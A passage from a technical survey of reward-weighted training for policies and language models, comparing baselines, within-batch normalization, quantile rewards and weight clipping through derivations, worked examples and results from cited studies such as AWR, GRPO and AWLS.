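In AWR, the baseline makes up for a missing normalizer, Z. Peng and colleagues derive the baseline by maximizing the improvement over the policy that collected the data, whereas earlier methods maximized the total return. Both objectives have the same exact solution, because subtracting a baseline divides all the weights in a given state by the same number, and normalizing by Z cancels that division. But AWR leaves Z out, which Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues (2021) describe in *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* as setting it to 1. The baseline therefore affects training, as a rough substitute for β log Z.

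AWR did far better than RWR on most of the standard simulated tasks. These are average final returns over five training runs with different random seeds:

| Task | RWR | AWR |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 1,400 | 9,136 |
| Hopper (one-legged) | 605 | 3,405 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 406 | 5,813 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 185 | 229 |

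The gap between RWR and AWR varied by task. When Peng and colleagues trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, RWR scored 0.03 and AWR scored 0.78 on a humanoid cartwheel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both scored 0.86 on a dog's trot.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the baseline. AWR also trains on the 50,000 most recent steps, including those from earlier policies, whereas RWR uses only the latest batch. AWR also estimates returns by combining observed rewards with the value network's predictions, which makes the estimates less noisy. Peng and colleagues removed these components one at a time in the ablations mentioned earlier. Removing the baseline or the older data noticeably hurt performance, while using only the observed returns still gave competitive results on some tasks.

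Even the ablation may overstate the effect of a baseline at a well-chosen temperature. The paper's β of 0.05 and cap of 20 would give every raw return above 0.15 the same weight, so training without a baseline would be close to plain imitation once most returns passed that level. A higher β might have recovered some of the lost performance.

The size of the benchmark gap also depends on details unrelated to the weights. Furuta and colleagues reproduced the original AWR results under the original settings. In their own comparison, with ten seeds and a common training length for each task, AWR scored 5,742 on HalfCheetah and 3,085 on Hopper. On the four-legged walker, changing only the network sizes moved AWR's score from 35 to 1,127, a 32-fold difference. This is slightly larger than the 28-fold gap between RWR and AWR on the same task in the original paper. The ablation is better evidence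 for the baseline than the comparison with RWR, but it comes from a setting where states rarely repeat. A language model trained on several responses per prompt, with weights normalized within the prompt, already gets much of the benefit of a baseline.

### Linear weights on the model's own responses

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses and the weight is the reward itself. The gradient is the average of r ∇log π_θ(y|x). Subtracting a constant b does not change this average, because

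$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so a constant added to every reward cancels out of the gradient on average. In a small sample it does not cancel, and subtracting a baseline removes this noise. Suppose a model gives the eight responses in the batch equal probability and its only parameters are eight logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities. The variance of the gradient from a single response, summed over the logits, is 4.6 with no baseline and 1.1 with the mean reward subtracted. Using four times as many responses would reduce the variance by the same factor. Adding 100 to every reward would raise the variance without a baseline to about 9,100 but leave the variance with the mean subtracted at 1.1.

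The mean is not always the best constant. *VGAS* (2026), which applies this theory to steering text-generating diffusion models, gives the baseline with the lowest variance as

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,Q]}{\mathbb{E}[Q]},$$

where Q is the squared length of the gradient of the log-likelihood. This is an average of the rewards in which responses with large gradients count for more, and it equals the mean reward when R and Q are uncorrelated. If b* is positive, any baseline between 0 and 2b* is better than none.

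A baseline outside that range can do harm. Suppose a model gives a correct answer (reward 1) with probability 0.9 and a wrong one (reward 0) with probability 0.1. The mean reward is 0.9, but b* is only 0.1, because the unlikely wrong answer has a much larger gradient. The table shows the gradient for the correct answer's logit after a single sample.

| Baseline | If the answer is correct | If the answer is wrong | Average |
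|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| b* = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

All three estimates are correct on average. In this small example, the best baseline, b*, removes all the noise, while the mean makes the standard deviation eight times as large as with no baseline. Most methods use the mean anyway because it is simple to estimate, while b* requires the gradient of each response separately.

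### Linear weights on fixed data

The cancellation fails when the responses come from a fixed dataset, because the average is then over the data distribution μ and not over the model's own responses. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r-b)\log\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[r\log\pi_\theta\big] - b\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The last term is b times the objective of plain imitation. A positive baseline subtracts imitation from the objective and a negative one adds it. The gradient of this term is zero while the model matches μ, as it does at the start of training on its own responses, but not after the model moves away from μ.

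In the batch of eight, a model that fits the linear weights exactly has an average reward of 2.75 with b = 0. With b = −4, which adds 4 to every reward, the average falls to 2.25, closer to the 2.00 of plain imitation. Lowering the baseline has roughly the same effect as raising the temperature of exponential weights. If m is the mean reward and A = r − m is the advantage, then r − b is proportional to 1 + A/(m − b), which for small advantages is close to exp(A/β) with β = m − b. With b = 0 and m = 2, the matching temperature is 2, at which exponential weights give an average reward of 2.71. Once b exceeds the lowest reward in the data, some weights are negative.

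A correction can make a baseline unbiased even when the responses come from a different model. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, train a model to match a chosen target distribution, for example one where half of the generated texts mention women. They subtract the baseline from the weight itself, outside any exponential, and multiply it by the ratio of the response's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. For a target with exponential reward weights, the corrected weight is

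$$\exp(r/\beta) - Z(x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

The baseline-subtracted weight is positive for a response that the model produces too rarely relative to the target, negative for one it produces too often, and zero when the two match. Ordinary exponential weights stay positive even when the model matches the target, so their gradient is zero only on average and individual batches still change the model.

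Korbak and colleagues found in tests that this baseline helped the model meet constraints on the topic, sentiment and gender balance of its text, made training more stable with small batches and lowered the variance of the gradient. Z does not depend on the model being trained, so they could estimate it from samples collected throughout the run. The correction requires the probability of each response under its source, which is unknown for text written by people. It also changes as the model changes, so the weights can't be computed once before training. Zhu and colleagues also subtract a baseline from their normalized weights, to deal with a problem they found in small batches. Their responses come from a recent copy of the model, so even a constant baseline should introduce little bias.

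### The model's success rate as a baseline

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* uses a baseline to decide how much to learn from each expert answer. For every question, the model generates two answers, and an automatic checker marks each right or wrong. The expert's answer gets a weight of 1 − p, where p is the share marked right. With two answers, the weight can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, but on average it equals 1 minus the model's true chance of answering correctly.

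The derivation starts from reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. The baseline is the model's success rate p, the constant closest to the reward in mean squared error, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − p. The method then replaces the model's correct answers with the expert's, treats a correct answer as certain to appear, and drops the term for wrong answers. The paper calls the result a surrogate, not an algebraic identity. It also proves that the gradient's mean squared size is smaller than in ordinary fine-tuning, but weights below 1 always have this effect, because they shrink the useful part of the gradient along with the noise.

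With one expert answer per question, subtracting a baseline shifts training towards questions the model gets wrong more often, but it can't favour one response to a question over another. A question with a 10% success rate gets nine times the weight of one with a 90% success rate. In the example without a baseline, the easy prompt got almost all the weight.

In the experiments, three Qwen3 models trained on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions with worked answers from a much larger model. The comparison also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method whose baseline is the mean reward of a group of responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

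| Model size | Test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight 1 − p | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | MATH-500 | 22.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| 0.6B | GPQA-Diamond | 14.1 | 15.7 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| 1.7B | MATH-500 | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| 1.7B | GPQA-Diamond | 25.8 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 28.8 |
| 4B | MATH-500 | 69.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 |
| 4B | GPQA-Diamond | 10.1 | 27.3 | 32.3 | 30.3 |

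The weighting matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning in every row, though GRPO did better on the two smaller models. Given 16 attempts per problem, the weighted 4B model solved 11 of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, compared with 8 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Part of the gain may come from training less. At 1.7B, ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse, and the weighted version ended close to where it started. A control run trained the 0.6B model with random weights that had the same average as the real ones. It scored 21.4 on MATH-500 and 15.2 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 24.0 and 20.7 for the real weights from four attempts per question. The smaller average weight therefore doesn't explain the result at 0.6B, but the larger models had no such control. The GPQA-Diamond scores at 0.6B are hard to interpret because guessing among four options would score 25%, so an increase from 15%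 to 21% may mean only that the model gave a readable answer more often.

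## What happens when rewards are rescaled within a batch?

The word "normalization" covers two operations. Dividing the weights by their sum keeps their ratios and gives every batch the same total weight. Rescaling the rewards before exponentiation changes the ratios, because it changes the temperature, often by a different factor for each batch.

### Dividing the weights by their sum

Applying a softmax across the batch to the rewards divided by β gives exponential weights that sum to 1, so a batch with several excellent responses no longer causes a much larger step than other batches.

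The drawback is a bias in small batches. With a batch of one, the only example gets a weight of 1 whatever its reward, so training is plain imitation. In larger batches, each example is weighted only relative to the few others in its batch. In a batch of two, for example, a response with reward 0 gets half the weight if the other response also has reward 0.

Suppose training draws random batches from the eight responses used throughout, with β = 1. With the original weights, a model that fits the weighted data exactly has an average reward of 3.22. Dividing the weights by their sum within each batch of two lowers the average to 2.51, about what β = 2.9 would give without the division. This bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the batch size, and is below 0.05 with batches of 32. Dividing by the average weight over the whole dataset avoids the bias because that average is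 the same for every batch. The bias also disappears if every batch consists of all eight responses, although eight responses may still represent the full range of possible responses poorly.

### Rescaling the rewards changes the temperature

The most common rescaling is standardization, or z-scoring, which subtracts the batch mean m and divides by the batch standard deviation s. The weight becomes

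$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r-m}{s\,\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{-m}{s\,\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{s\,\beta}\right).$$

The first factor is the same for the whole batch. The second is an exponential weight with temperature sβ in the original units of reward. In the batch of eight, s is 1.22, so standardizing the rewards and using β = 1 gives the same weight ratios as using β = 1.22 on the raw rewards.

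Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest reward and divides by the range, so every reward falls between 0 and 1 and the effective temperature is β times the range. Rank scaling replaces each reward with its position in the sorted batch. Some programs divide rewards by a running average of their size, so that the temperature changes slowly from batch to batch. PopArt, a related technique for value networks, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the network's target values. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer to keep the predictions the same.

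The table shows how these methods differ when a faulty scorer creates an outlier by recording the best response's reward as 40 instead of 4. With the values of β used, the methods give roughly similar weights when the reward is recorded correctly.

| Method | Temperature in reward units: original, with error | Best response's share: original, with error | Weight of r = 3 relative to r = 0: original, with error |
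|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling, β = 1 | 1, 1 | 47%, 100% | 20, 20 |
| Standardized, β = 1 | 1.2, 12.7 | 40%, 74% | 11.6, 1.3 |
| Min-max, β = 1/3 | 1.3, 13.3 | 38%, 72% | 9.5, 1.3 |
| Ranks, β = 1/3 | varies | 37%, 37% | 10.6, 10.6 |

Standardization and min-max scaling keep the outlier from taking all the weight, but they raise the temperature so much that the other seven responses get almost equal weights. Ranks are unaffected because the order has not changed.

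Rescaling also changes the meaning of β. With raw rewards, β is the amount of reward that offsets one nat of divergence, so a dataset with larger differences in reward moves the model further. After standardization, the divergence for normally distributed rewards is 1/(2β²) nats whatever their original spread, or half a nat at β = 1. The same β can therefore be used across tasks with different reward units, but the model moves just as far when the differences in reward are trivial or only noise.

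The standard deviation is an estimate. For normally distributed rewards, its typical error is about 25% with eight examples and 4% with 256, and the temperature varies by the same percentage. When each prompt has two responses, standardizing within the prompt always turns unequal rewards into −1 and +1. At β = 1, the better response then gets 7.4 times the weight of the worse one, even if their rewards differ by only 0.001.

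### Pass-or-fail rewards

Suppose a group of responses to one prompt has pass rate p, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so after standardization at temperature β a pass outweighs a failure by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right).$$

With raw rewards and β = 1, that factor is 2.7 at every pass rate. The next table shows how much it varies after standardization in groups of 16.

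| Passes out of 16 | Weight of a pass relative to a failure | ESS (out of 16) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 62 | 15.0 | 1.2 |

The ratio is lowest when half the responses pass, and equally high for a nearly impossible prompt and a nearly solved one. When only one response passes, it has 81% of the group's weight, so the model learns mainly from a guess if that response passed by luck, whereas with 15 passes the high ratio only removes the single failure.

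A group with one pass also has 2.4 times the total weight of a group with eight. Dividing each weight by its group's total would make the totals equal, but a pass in the one-pass group would still have 62 times the weight of a failure.

These figures apply when each prompt has its own standard deviation. If the program instead divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, every prompt has the same temperature, and a pass outweighs a failure by as much on easy prompts as on hard ones.

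Larger groups allow more extreme weight ratios. With one pass among 256 responses, the standardized rewards for a pass and a failure differ by 16, and the pass gets about 9 million times the weight of each failure. Standardization gives all groups the same typical spread of rewards but sets no useful limit on the largest weight.

### A guaranteed effective sample size

Min-max scaling does set a limit. *AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it to improve robot controllers trained on demonstrations of mixed quality. The method leaves the pretrained controller unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the random noise that the controller turns into movements. Exponential advantage weights, with the same form as in AWR, determine how closely the result should match each demonstrated action. They multiply a squared error instead of a log-likelihood.

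Tang and colleagues scale the advantages in each batch to lie between 0 and 1, multiply them by 3 (β = 1/3) and exponentiate. The smallest weight is therefore 1 and the largest is at most e³, or 20.1. They prove that the effective sample size in a batch of 256 is at least 46.

A short argument gives the same bound. Let every weight lie between 1 and R. Then (w − 1)(w − R) is never positive, which rearranges to w² ≤ (1 + R)w − R. Adding this up over n examples with average weight x gives

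$$\sum_i w_i^2 \;\le\; n\big[(1+R)x - R\big], \qquad \mathrm{ESS} \;\ge\; \frac{n\,x^2}{(1+R)x - R}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 2R/(1 + R), where it equals

$$\mathrm{ESS} \;\ge\; \frac{4nR}{(1+R)^2}.$$

The effective sample size is smallest when about one example in 21 has the largest weight and all the others have the smallest. For a batch of 256, that means 12 examples with weight 20.1 and 244 with weight 1, which gives an effective sample size of 46.3.

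The guaranteed fraction does not depend on the batch size, but it falls quickly as the temperature is lowered. It is 79% at β = 1, 42% at β = 0.5, 18% at β = 1/3 and 2.7% at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, the lower bound on the effective sample size for a batch of 256 is 0.05, which is useless because the effective sample size is never below 1. Real batches usually have a much larger effective sample size than the bound. If the scaled advantages in this batch were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its effective sample size at β = 0.1 would be about 51.

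Tang and colleagues point out that the bound does not show whether the advantages rank the actions correctly, so they tested the ranking separately. In simulated data, half clean and half deliberately disturbed, clean actions received 2.1 to 2.6 times the weight of disturbed ones, although the value estimates came only from task success.

They also marked the faults by hand in 70 successful demonstrations of a real robot inserting a tube. Among the hesitant steps, 71% had advantages in the lower half for their demonstration, as did 64% of the steps on detours. The figure for jerky movements was 51%, no better than chance, so the reward did not detect this fault and rescaling could not correct it.

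The temperature test covered four simulated tasks for a robot hand, such as opening a laptop and turning a tap. The success rates are approximate.

| β | Min-max scaled advantages | Raw advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 46.5% |
| 1/3 | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.2 | 60.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 58.5% | 37.0% |

The original controller succeeded 55.2% of the time, and training with equal weights gave 55.9%. Randomly shuffling the advantages among the examples gave 55.3%, so the benefit of weighting came from which actions had high weights.

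The scaled version varied by only three points while β changed tenfold. Tang and colleagues attribute the poor results with raw advantages to weight falling on too few examples. That fits the decline at low β, but it probably doesn't explain the result at β = 1. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the true advantages lie between −1 and 1, and the largest weight at β = 1 should be at most 7.4 times the smallest. Weights this similar should perform about as well as equal weights, yet the success rate was nine points lower than with equal weights. Value estimates outside the possible range could be one reason. The experiment supports min-max scaling in this setup, but the 13-point gap at β = 1 doesn't reliably measure its benefit.

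### Dividing linear weights

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses weights that are linear in the reward, and with such weights the choice of divisor changes the objective. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the group's mean reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Some methods skip the division, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by the mean reward instead.

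With pass-or-fail rewards that aren't divided by anything, the expected gradient for a prompt is the gradient of its pass rate p. Dividing the rewards by a quantity that depends only on p multiplies that gradient by the quantity's reciprocal. The table lists these multipliers for large groups, then the multiplier for dividing by the mean reward of 16 responses.

| Divisor | Multiplier | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
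|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Mean | 1/p | 20 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Mean of 16 responses | (1 − (1−p)¹⁶)/p | 11.2 | 2.0 | 1.05 |

Dividing rewards by their mean or their standard deviation gives more weight to hard prompts, but dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to prompts that the model has nearly solved. Without division, training maximizes the average of p, the pass rate on each prompt. Dividing by the mean maximizes the average of log p, and dividing by the standard deviation maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p.

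Prompts with a pass rate p near 0 or 1 affect training less than their multipliers suggest, because such a pass rate responds weakly to changes in the model. The gradient of p is p(1−p) times the gradient of the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The weight on the log-odds gradient is therefore p(1−p) with no division, √(p(1−p)) with division by the standard deviation, and 1−p with division by the mean. These weights are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.95 at p = 0.05, and 0.05, 0.22 and 0.05 at p = 0.95, so only division by the mean gives hard prompts more weight than easy ones.

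For pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the mean is also a way of dividing the weights by their sum. If a prompt has K correct responses, each gets a weight of 1/K and the wrong ones get zero, before any baseline is subtracted. The model therefore learns to imitate its own correct responses, with the same total weight for every prompt that has at least one.

In this case, we can also calculate the small-batch bias exactly. When a group of N responses contains a success, the expected value of the average gradient over its successes is the gradient of log p, which is 1/p times the gradient of p. When it contains none, the gradient is zero. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1−p)ᴺ, so the expected gradient is (1 − (1−p)ᴺ)/p times the gradient of p, which gives the last row of the table. This multiplier is 1 when N = 1, the same as with no division, and approaches 1/p as N grows. For a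 prompt with a 5% pass rate, 16 responses give just over half of 1/p.

The paper's practical version subtracts the mean reward, then divides by the mean, and skips groups with no success. With eight responses and one success, the success has an advantage of 7 and each failure has −1. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would give 2.6 and −0.38, which have the same ratio. When the weights are linear, the divisor changes only how much each prompt counts, not the relative weights of its responses.

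### Experiments with the three divisors

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* first tested dividing by the mean reward on image classification, where ordinary supervised training maximizes the log-probability of the correct label exactly. With enough samples per image, the method closely matched supervised training. Reinforcement learning without this division made little progress when the initial pass rate was low, even with many samples.

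The second test trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to navigate mazes from a set of one million. Dividing rewards by their mean did better with four responses per maze than leaving them undivided did with 128. With 16 responses, it also did better than GRPO with 128. These large differences are plausible because sampling a rarely solved maze a few more times still produces a small average gradient unless the objective gives that maze more weight.

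The advantage of dividing by the mean took longer to appear with a small, fixed set of problems. A 360-million-parameter model made up to 50 training passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and training without division reached their highest accuracy after about ten passes. Dividing by the mean was slower at first, but overtook both after about 30 passes and finished with higher accuracy. It also better preserved the chance that at least one of several attempts would be correct, which fell sharply with the other two methods.

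In the largest test, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. Dividing by the mean matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer, the models trained this way needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer attempts than the GRPO models to reach the same success rate. The method assumes pass-or-fail rewards, so these results don't show how it would perform with graded scores.

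In a smaller study, *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write computer programs together with specifications that a verifier could check. Early runs showed no large or consistent difference in final performance between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. These runs were not a controlled comparison, and Yang chose the mean because of its mathematical link to log p. The experiments on mazes and mathematics problems are much better evidence, but Yang's experience suggests that the benefit may depend on the task or on other parts of the training method.

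### The case against dividing by the standard deviation

Standardization discards the size of the reward differences between responses. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a group with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After standardization, both groups become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With exponential weights at β = 1, the best response in each group then has 11.6 times the weight of the worst. With raw rewards, the ratio would be 2.7 in the first group and 1.1 in the second.

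The second group's differences may be mostly scoring error. Weng and colleagues scored writing and instruction-following tasks with a language model that graded each response on a list of criteria and on overall quality, plus program checks for requirements such as length. To measure reliability, they scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. Between scorings, 18.6% of advantages changed sign without the program checks and 11.8% with them. Many responses were so close to the group average that their scores did not reliably place them above or below it. Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges these uncertain differences, so they can affect training as much as the differences in a group with widely spread scores.

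Weng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without dividing each group's advantages by their standard deviation. The version without the division multiplied every advantage by 6 instead, to keep typical step sizes similar. This is equivalent to dividing every group by a standard deviation of 0.167, so groups with a smaller spread than that had less influence than under standardization, and groups with a larger spread had more. The two versions performed similarly at first, but the one without standardization later improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on a test of instruction following. Weng and colleagues describe this as a diagnostic experiment, and it used a different scoring model from their main runs. It supports their argument but doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

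A related problem arises as the model approaches perfect scores on the training problems. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) studies training in which a second network, the critic, estimates the baseline and the program standardizes advantages over the whole batch. The true advantages approach zero and the updates should shrink too, but dividing by the standard deviation prevents this. In a simplified case with one failure among 1,024 responses, the division multiplies every advantage, and any baseline error in it, by 32.

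Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so training should reach a nearly perfect score. Removing the standardization left the training reward about the same but improved accuracy on a separate competition, AIME 2025. With standardization, the advantages kept growing in size late in training. On a larger set of 40,300 problems, removing standardization gave only modest gains, probably because the model had not yet mastered the training data. The problem therefore seems to matter most near the end of training or on small datasets.

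Weighted likelihood training on a fixed dataset should mostly avoid this late-stage problem. If the rewards and baselines don't change, their standard deviation stays the same, however well the model fits the data. Near-ties remain a problem if each prompt's rewards are divided by their own standard deviation. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole dataset solves the problem of units, keeps small differences small, and gives every batch the same temperature.

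### Rewards with several parts

Standardization can also change the balance between parts of a reward. In *The Overthinker's DIET*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with shorter answers. Subtracting a length penalty from the correctness reward and standardizing the result would make the strength of the penalty depend on the pass rate.

For example, suppose that the length penalty has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group and is unrelated to correctness. At a pass rate of 50%, the combined standard deviation is 0.51, so a difference of one standard deviation in the penalty becomes 0.2 after division. The same difference becomes 0.42 at a pass rate of 95%, and 1.0 if the responses are all correct or all wrong. With exponential weights at β = 1, a difference of 1.0 multiplies a response's weight by 2.7, compared with 1.2 at a pass rate of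 50%. The penalty therefore favors short responses most strongly on prompts the model always solves, where this may be desirable, and on prompts it never solves, where a longer answer might help.

Chen and colleagues instead standardize correctness and length separately, then combine them with a chosen weight. They compared the two approaches on a 1.5-billion-parameter model at several penalty strengths, and separate standardization kept accuracy higher as answers got shorter. Their full method also adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of each problem, and it did not work acceptably without separate standardization. With separate standardization, the full method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.6% to 50.2% and shortened the average answer from 10,280 tokens to 6,097.

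### Ranks and quantiles

A quantile reward replaces each raw reward with the share of responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response better than 90% of the alternatives gets 0.9, whatever units the scorer uses. If there are no ties, and the comparison responses come from the same distribution as the training data, the quantiles q are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. The per-prompt normalizer then has an exact formula:

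$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

At β = 1/3, Z is 6.4 for every prompt, so it need not be estimated separately for each one. Such separate estimation was a likely cause of the failures in the robot-hand experiments of Nair and colleagues. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), a 2025 method for training language models, relies on Z being the same for every prompt.

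The effective sample size also has a simple formula. The average squared weight is (β/2)(e^{2/β} − 1), so

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} = 2\beta\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right).$$

When rewards are replaced by their quantiles within the batch, the effective sample size (ESS) is 92% of the batch size at β = 1, 60% at β = 1/3 and 20% at β = 0.1. At low temperatures this fraction is close to 2β, so halving β halves the ESS. With normally distributed rewards, halving β raises the ESS fraction to the fourth power. Quantiles avoid this steeper drop because the best response can never be more than 1 above the worst.

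Even with an exact normalizer, the individual weights are inexact because the quantiles have to be estimated from a sample. With 16 comparison responses, the typical error in the estimated quantile of a middling response is 0.125, which changes its weight by a factor of 1.5 at β = 1/3 and 3.5 at β = 0.1.

Ties cause a different problem. With pass-or-fail rewards and a pass rate of p, the definition above gives every pass a quantile of 1 and every failure a quantile of 1 − p, so the two differ by only p. At β = 1 and a pass rate of 1/16, a pass has only 1.06 times the weight of a failure, compared with 62 times after standardization. Giving tied responses the average of their positions makes the difference exactly 0.5 at every pass rate, so a pass has 1.6 times the weight of a failure at β = 1 and 4.5 times at β = 1/3. With either way of handling ties, the quantiles are not evenly spread and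 the formula for Z does not hold.

Quantiles also discard more information about the size of differences than standardization does. Both methods give the same values for a group with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 as for one with rewards 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Quantiles also give those values for rewards 0, 0.01 and 1, while standardization gives different ones. This loss is acceptable when a scorer orders responses well but the gaps between its scores mean little, as with many reward models trained on comparisons. It is harder to justify when the reward has a natural scale, such as the share of a program's tests that pass.

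## What does clipping the weights cost?

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap, ω_max, with the cap. This makes the gradient less noisy by limiting how much any one example can contribute, but it also changes the distribution the model learns to imitate.

### Bias and variance

With a cap, a model that fits the weighted data exactly ends up at

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \mu(y\mid x)\,\min\{\exp(A/\beta),\ \omega_{\max}\}.$$

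A weight reaches the cap ω_max when the advantage reaches β ln ω_max. All responses above that point get the same weight, so training no longer favors the better ones among them. More data does not remove this bias, because it only brings the model closer to the target set by the clipped weights.

In return, the variance falls. No capped weight exceeds ω_max, so the sum of the squared weights is at most ω_max times the sum of the weights, which means that

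$$\mathrm{ESS} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\omega_{\max}}.$$

In the batch of eight at β = 0.25, subtracting the mean reward of 2 gives the best response a weight of 2,981. The two responses with reward 3 get 54.6 each, the two with reward 2 get 1 each, and the other three get less than 0.02 each. A cap of 20 lowers the top three weights to 20. The effective sample size (ESS) rises from 1.1 to 3.2, which reduces the standard deviation of the gradient by about 40%. But the cap also lowers the best response's share of the weight from 96% to 32%, and the average reward of a model that fits the weights exactly falls from 3.96 to 3.29.

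The top three responses now have equal weights and 97% of the total, so training is nearly the same as filtering for positive advantages, which gives an average reward of 3.33. Lowering the temperature further hardly changes this, because as β approaches zero, the capped weight approaches ω_max for every positive advantage and 0 for every negative one. With a cap, a low temperature therefore leads to filtered imitation instead of the greedy limit.

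Raising the temperature also reduces the noise. Without a cap, β = 0.92 gives the same average reward (3.29) and the same ESS (3.2) as β = 0.25 with a cap of 20. The uncapped weights have a KL divergence from the data of 0.62 nats, compared with 0.85 for the capped weights. Exponential weights always have the lowest divergence for a given average reward, so clipping cannot do better on this measure.

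Clipping can give a higher ESS. The table shows three sets of weights that raise the average reward by about the same amount when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

| Weights | Gain in average reward | ESS/n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 0.8σ | 1.25σ | 21% | 0.78 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5σ, capped at 20 | 1.26σ | 29% | 0.90 |
| Equal to the advantage, or 0 if it is negative | 1.25σ | 32% | 0.98 |

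Weights that are linear in the reward, with negative weights set to zero, give the highest possible ESS for a given gain in reward. Clipping brings exponential weights closer to that shape by capping the largest ones, which contribute most to the sum of squares. It is therefore a reasonable choice when noise is the main problem, but a worse one when staying close to the data matters more.

A cap makes no difference if each prompt has only one response and the model can memorize the data, since any positive weights then lead to plain imitation. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proves this for AWR and demonstrates it with a game in which a player has five moves to turn zeros into ones in a random string of bits. AWR's score began to fall at 8 bits, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to turn even one zero into a one. The paper's method weights several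 sampled actions in each state, so the actions compete for probability, and it still scored well with 30 bits.

### How the cap interacts with the baseline and temperature

The cap is a fixed number, so multiplying all the weights by a constant changes which of them reach it. The next table shows the effect of a cap of 20 on the eight responses.

| β | Baseline | Responses at the cap | ESS | Best response's share | Average reward |
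|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean | 0 | 3.4 | 47% | 3.22 |
| 1 | None | 3 | 5.0 | 25% | 2.89 |
| 0.25 | Mean | 3 | 3.2 | 32% | 3.29 |
| 0.25 | None | 7 | 7.1 | 14% | 2.27 |

Without a baseline, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 moves training towards plain imitation, the opposite of its usual effect. At β = 1 with no baseline, adding 3 to every reward would put all eight weights at the cap, so the rewards would no longer affect training.

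The baseline also affects how well a cap protects against scoring errors. Suppose again that a faulty scorer records the best response's reward as 40 instead of 4. At β = 1 with a baseline of 2, the cap limits that response to 71% of the weight, and the ratios among the other seven stay the same. But the error also raises the batch mean to 6.5. Subtracting this new mean makes the other seven weights so small that the faulty response gets 99.5% of the total even with the cap. The median reward is still 2, so using it as the baseline would keep the faulty response at 71%.

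*TRACE* (2026), a method for making language models safer in multi-turn conversations, takes a similar precaution by standardizing token scores with the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) before clipping them. The preferred responses in its data have a median length of only 14 words, so a few unusual tokens could dominate a mean and standard deviation.

### Caps in use, and the meaning of β = 0.05

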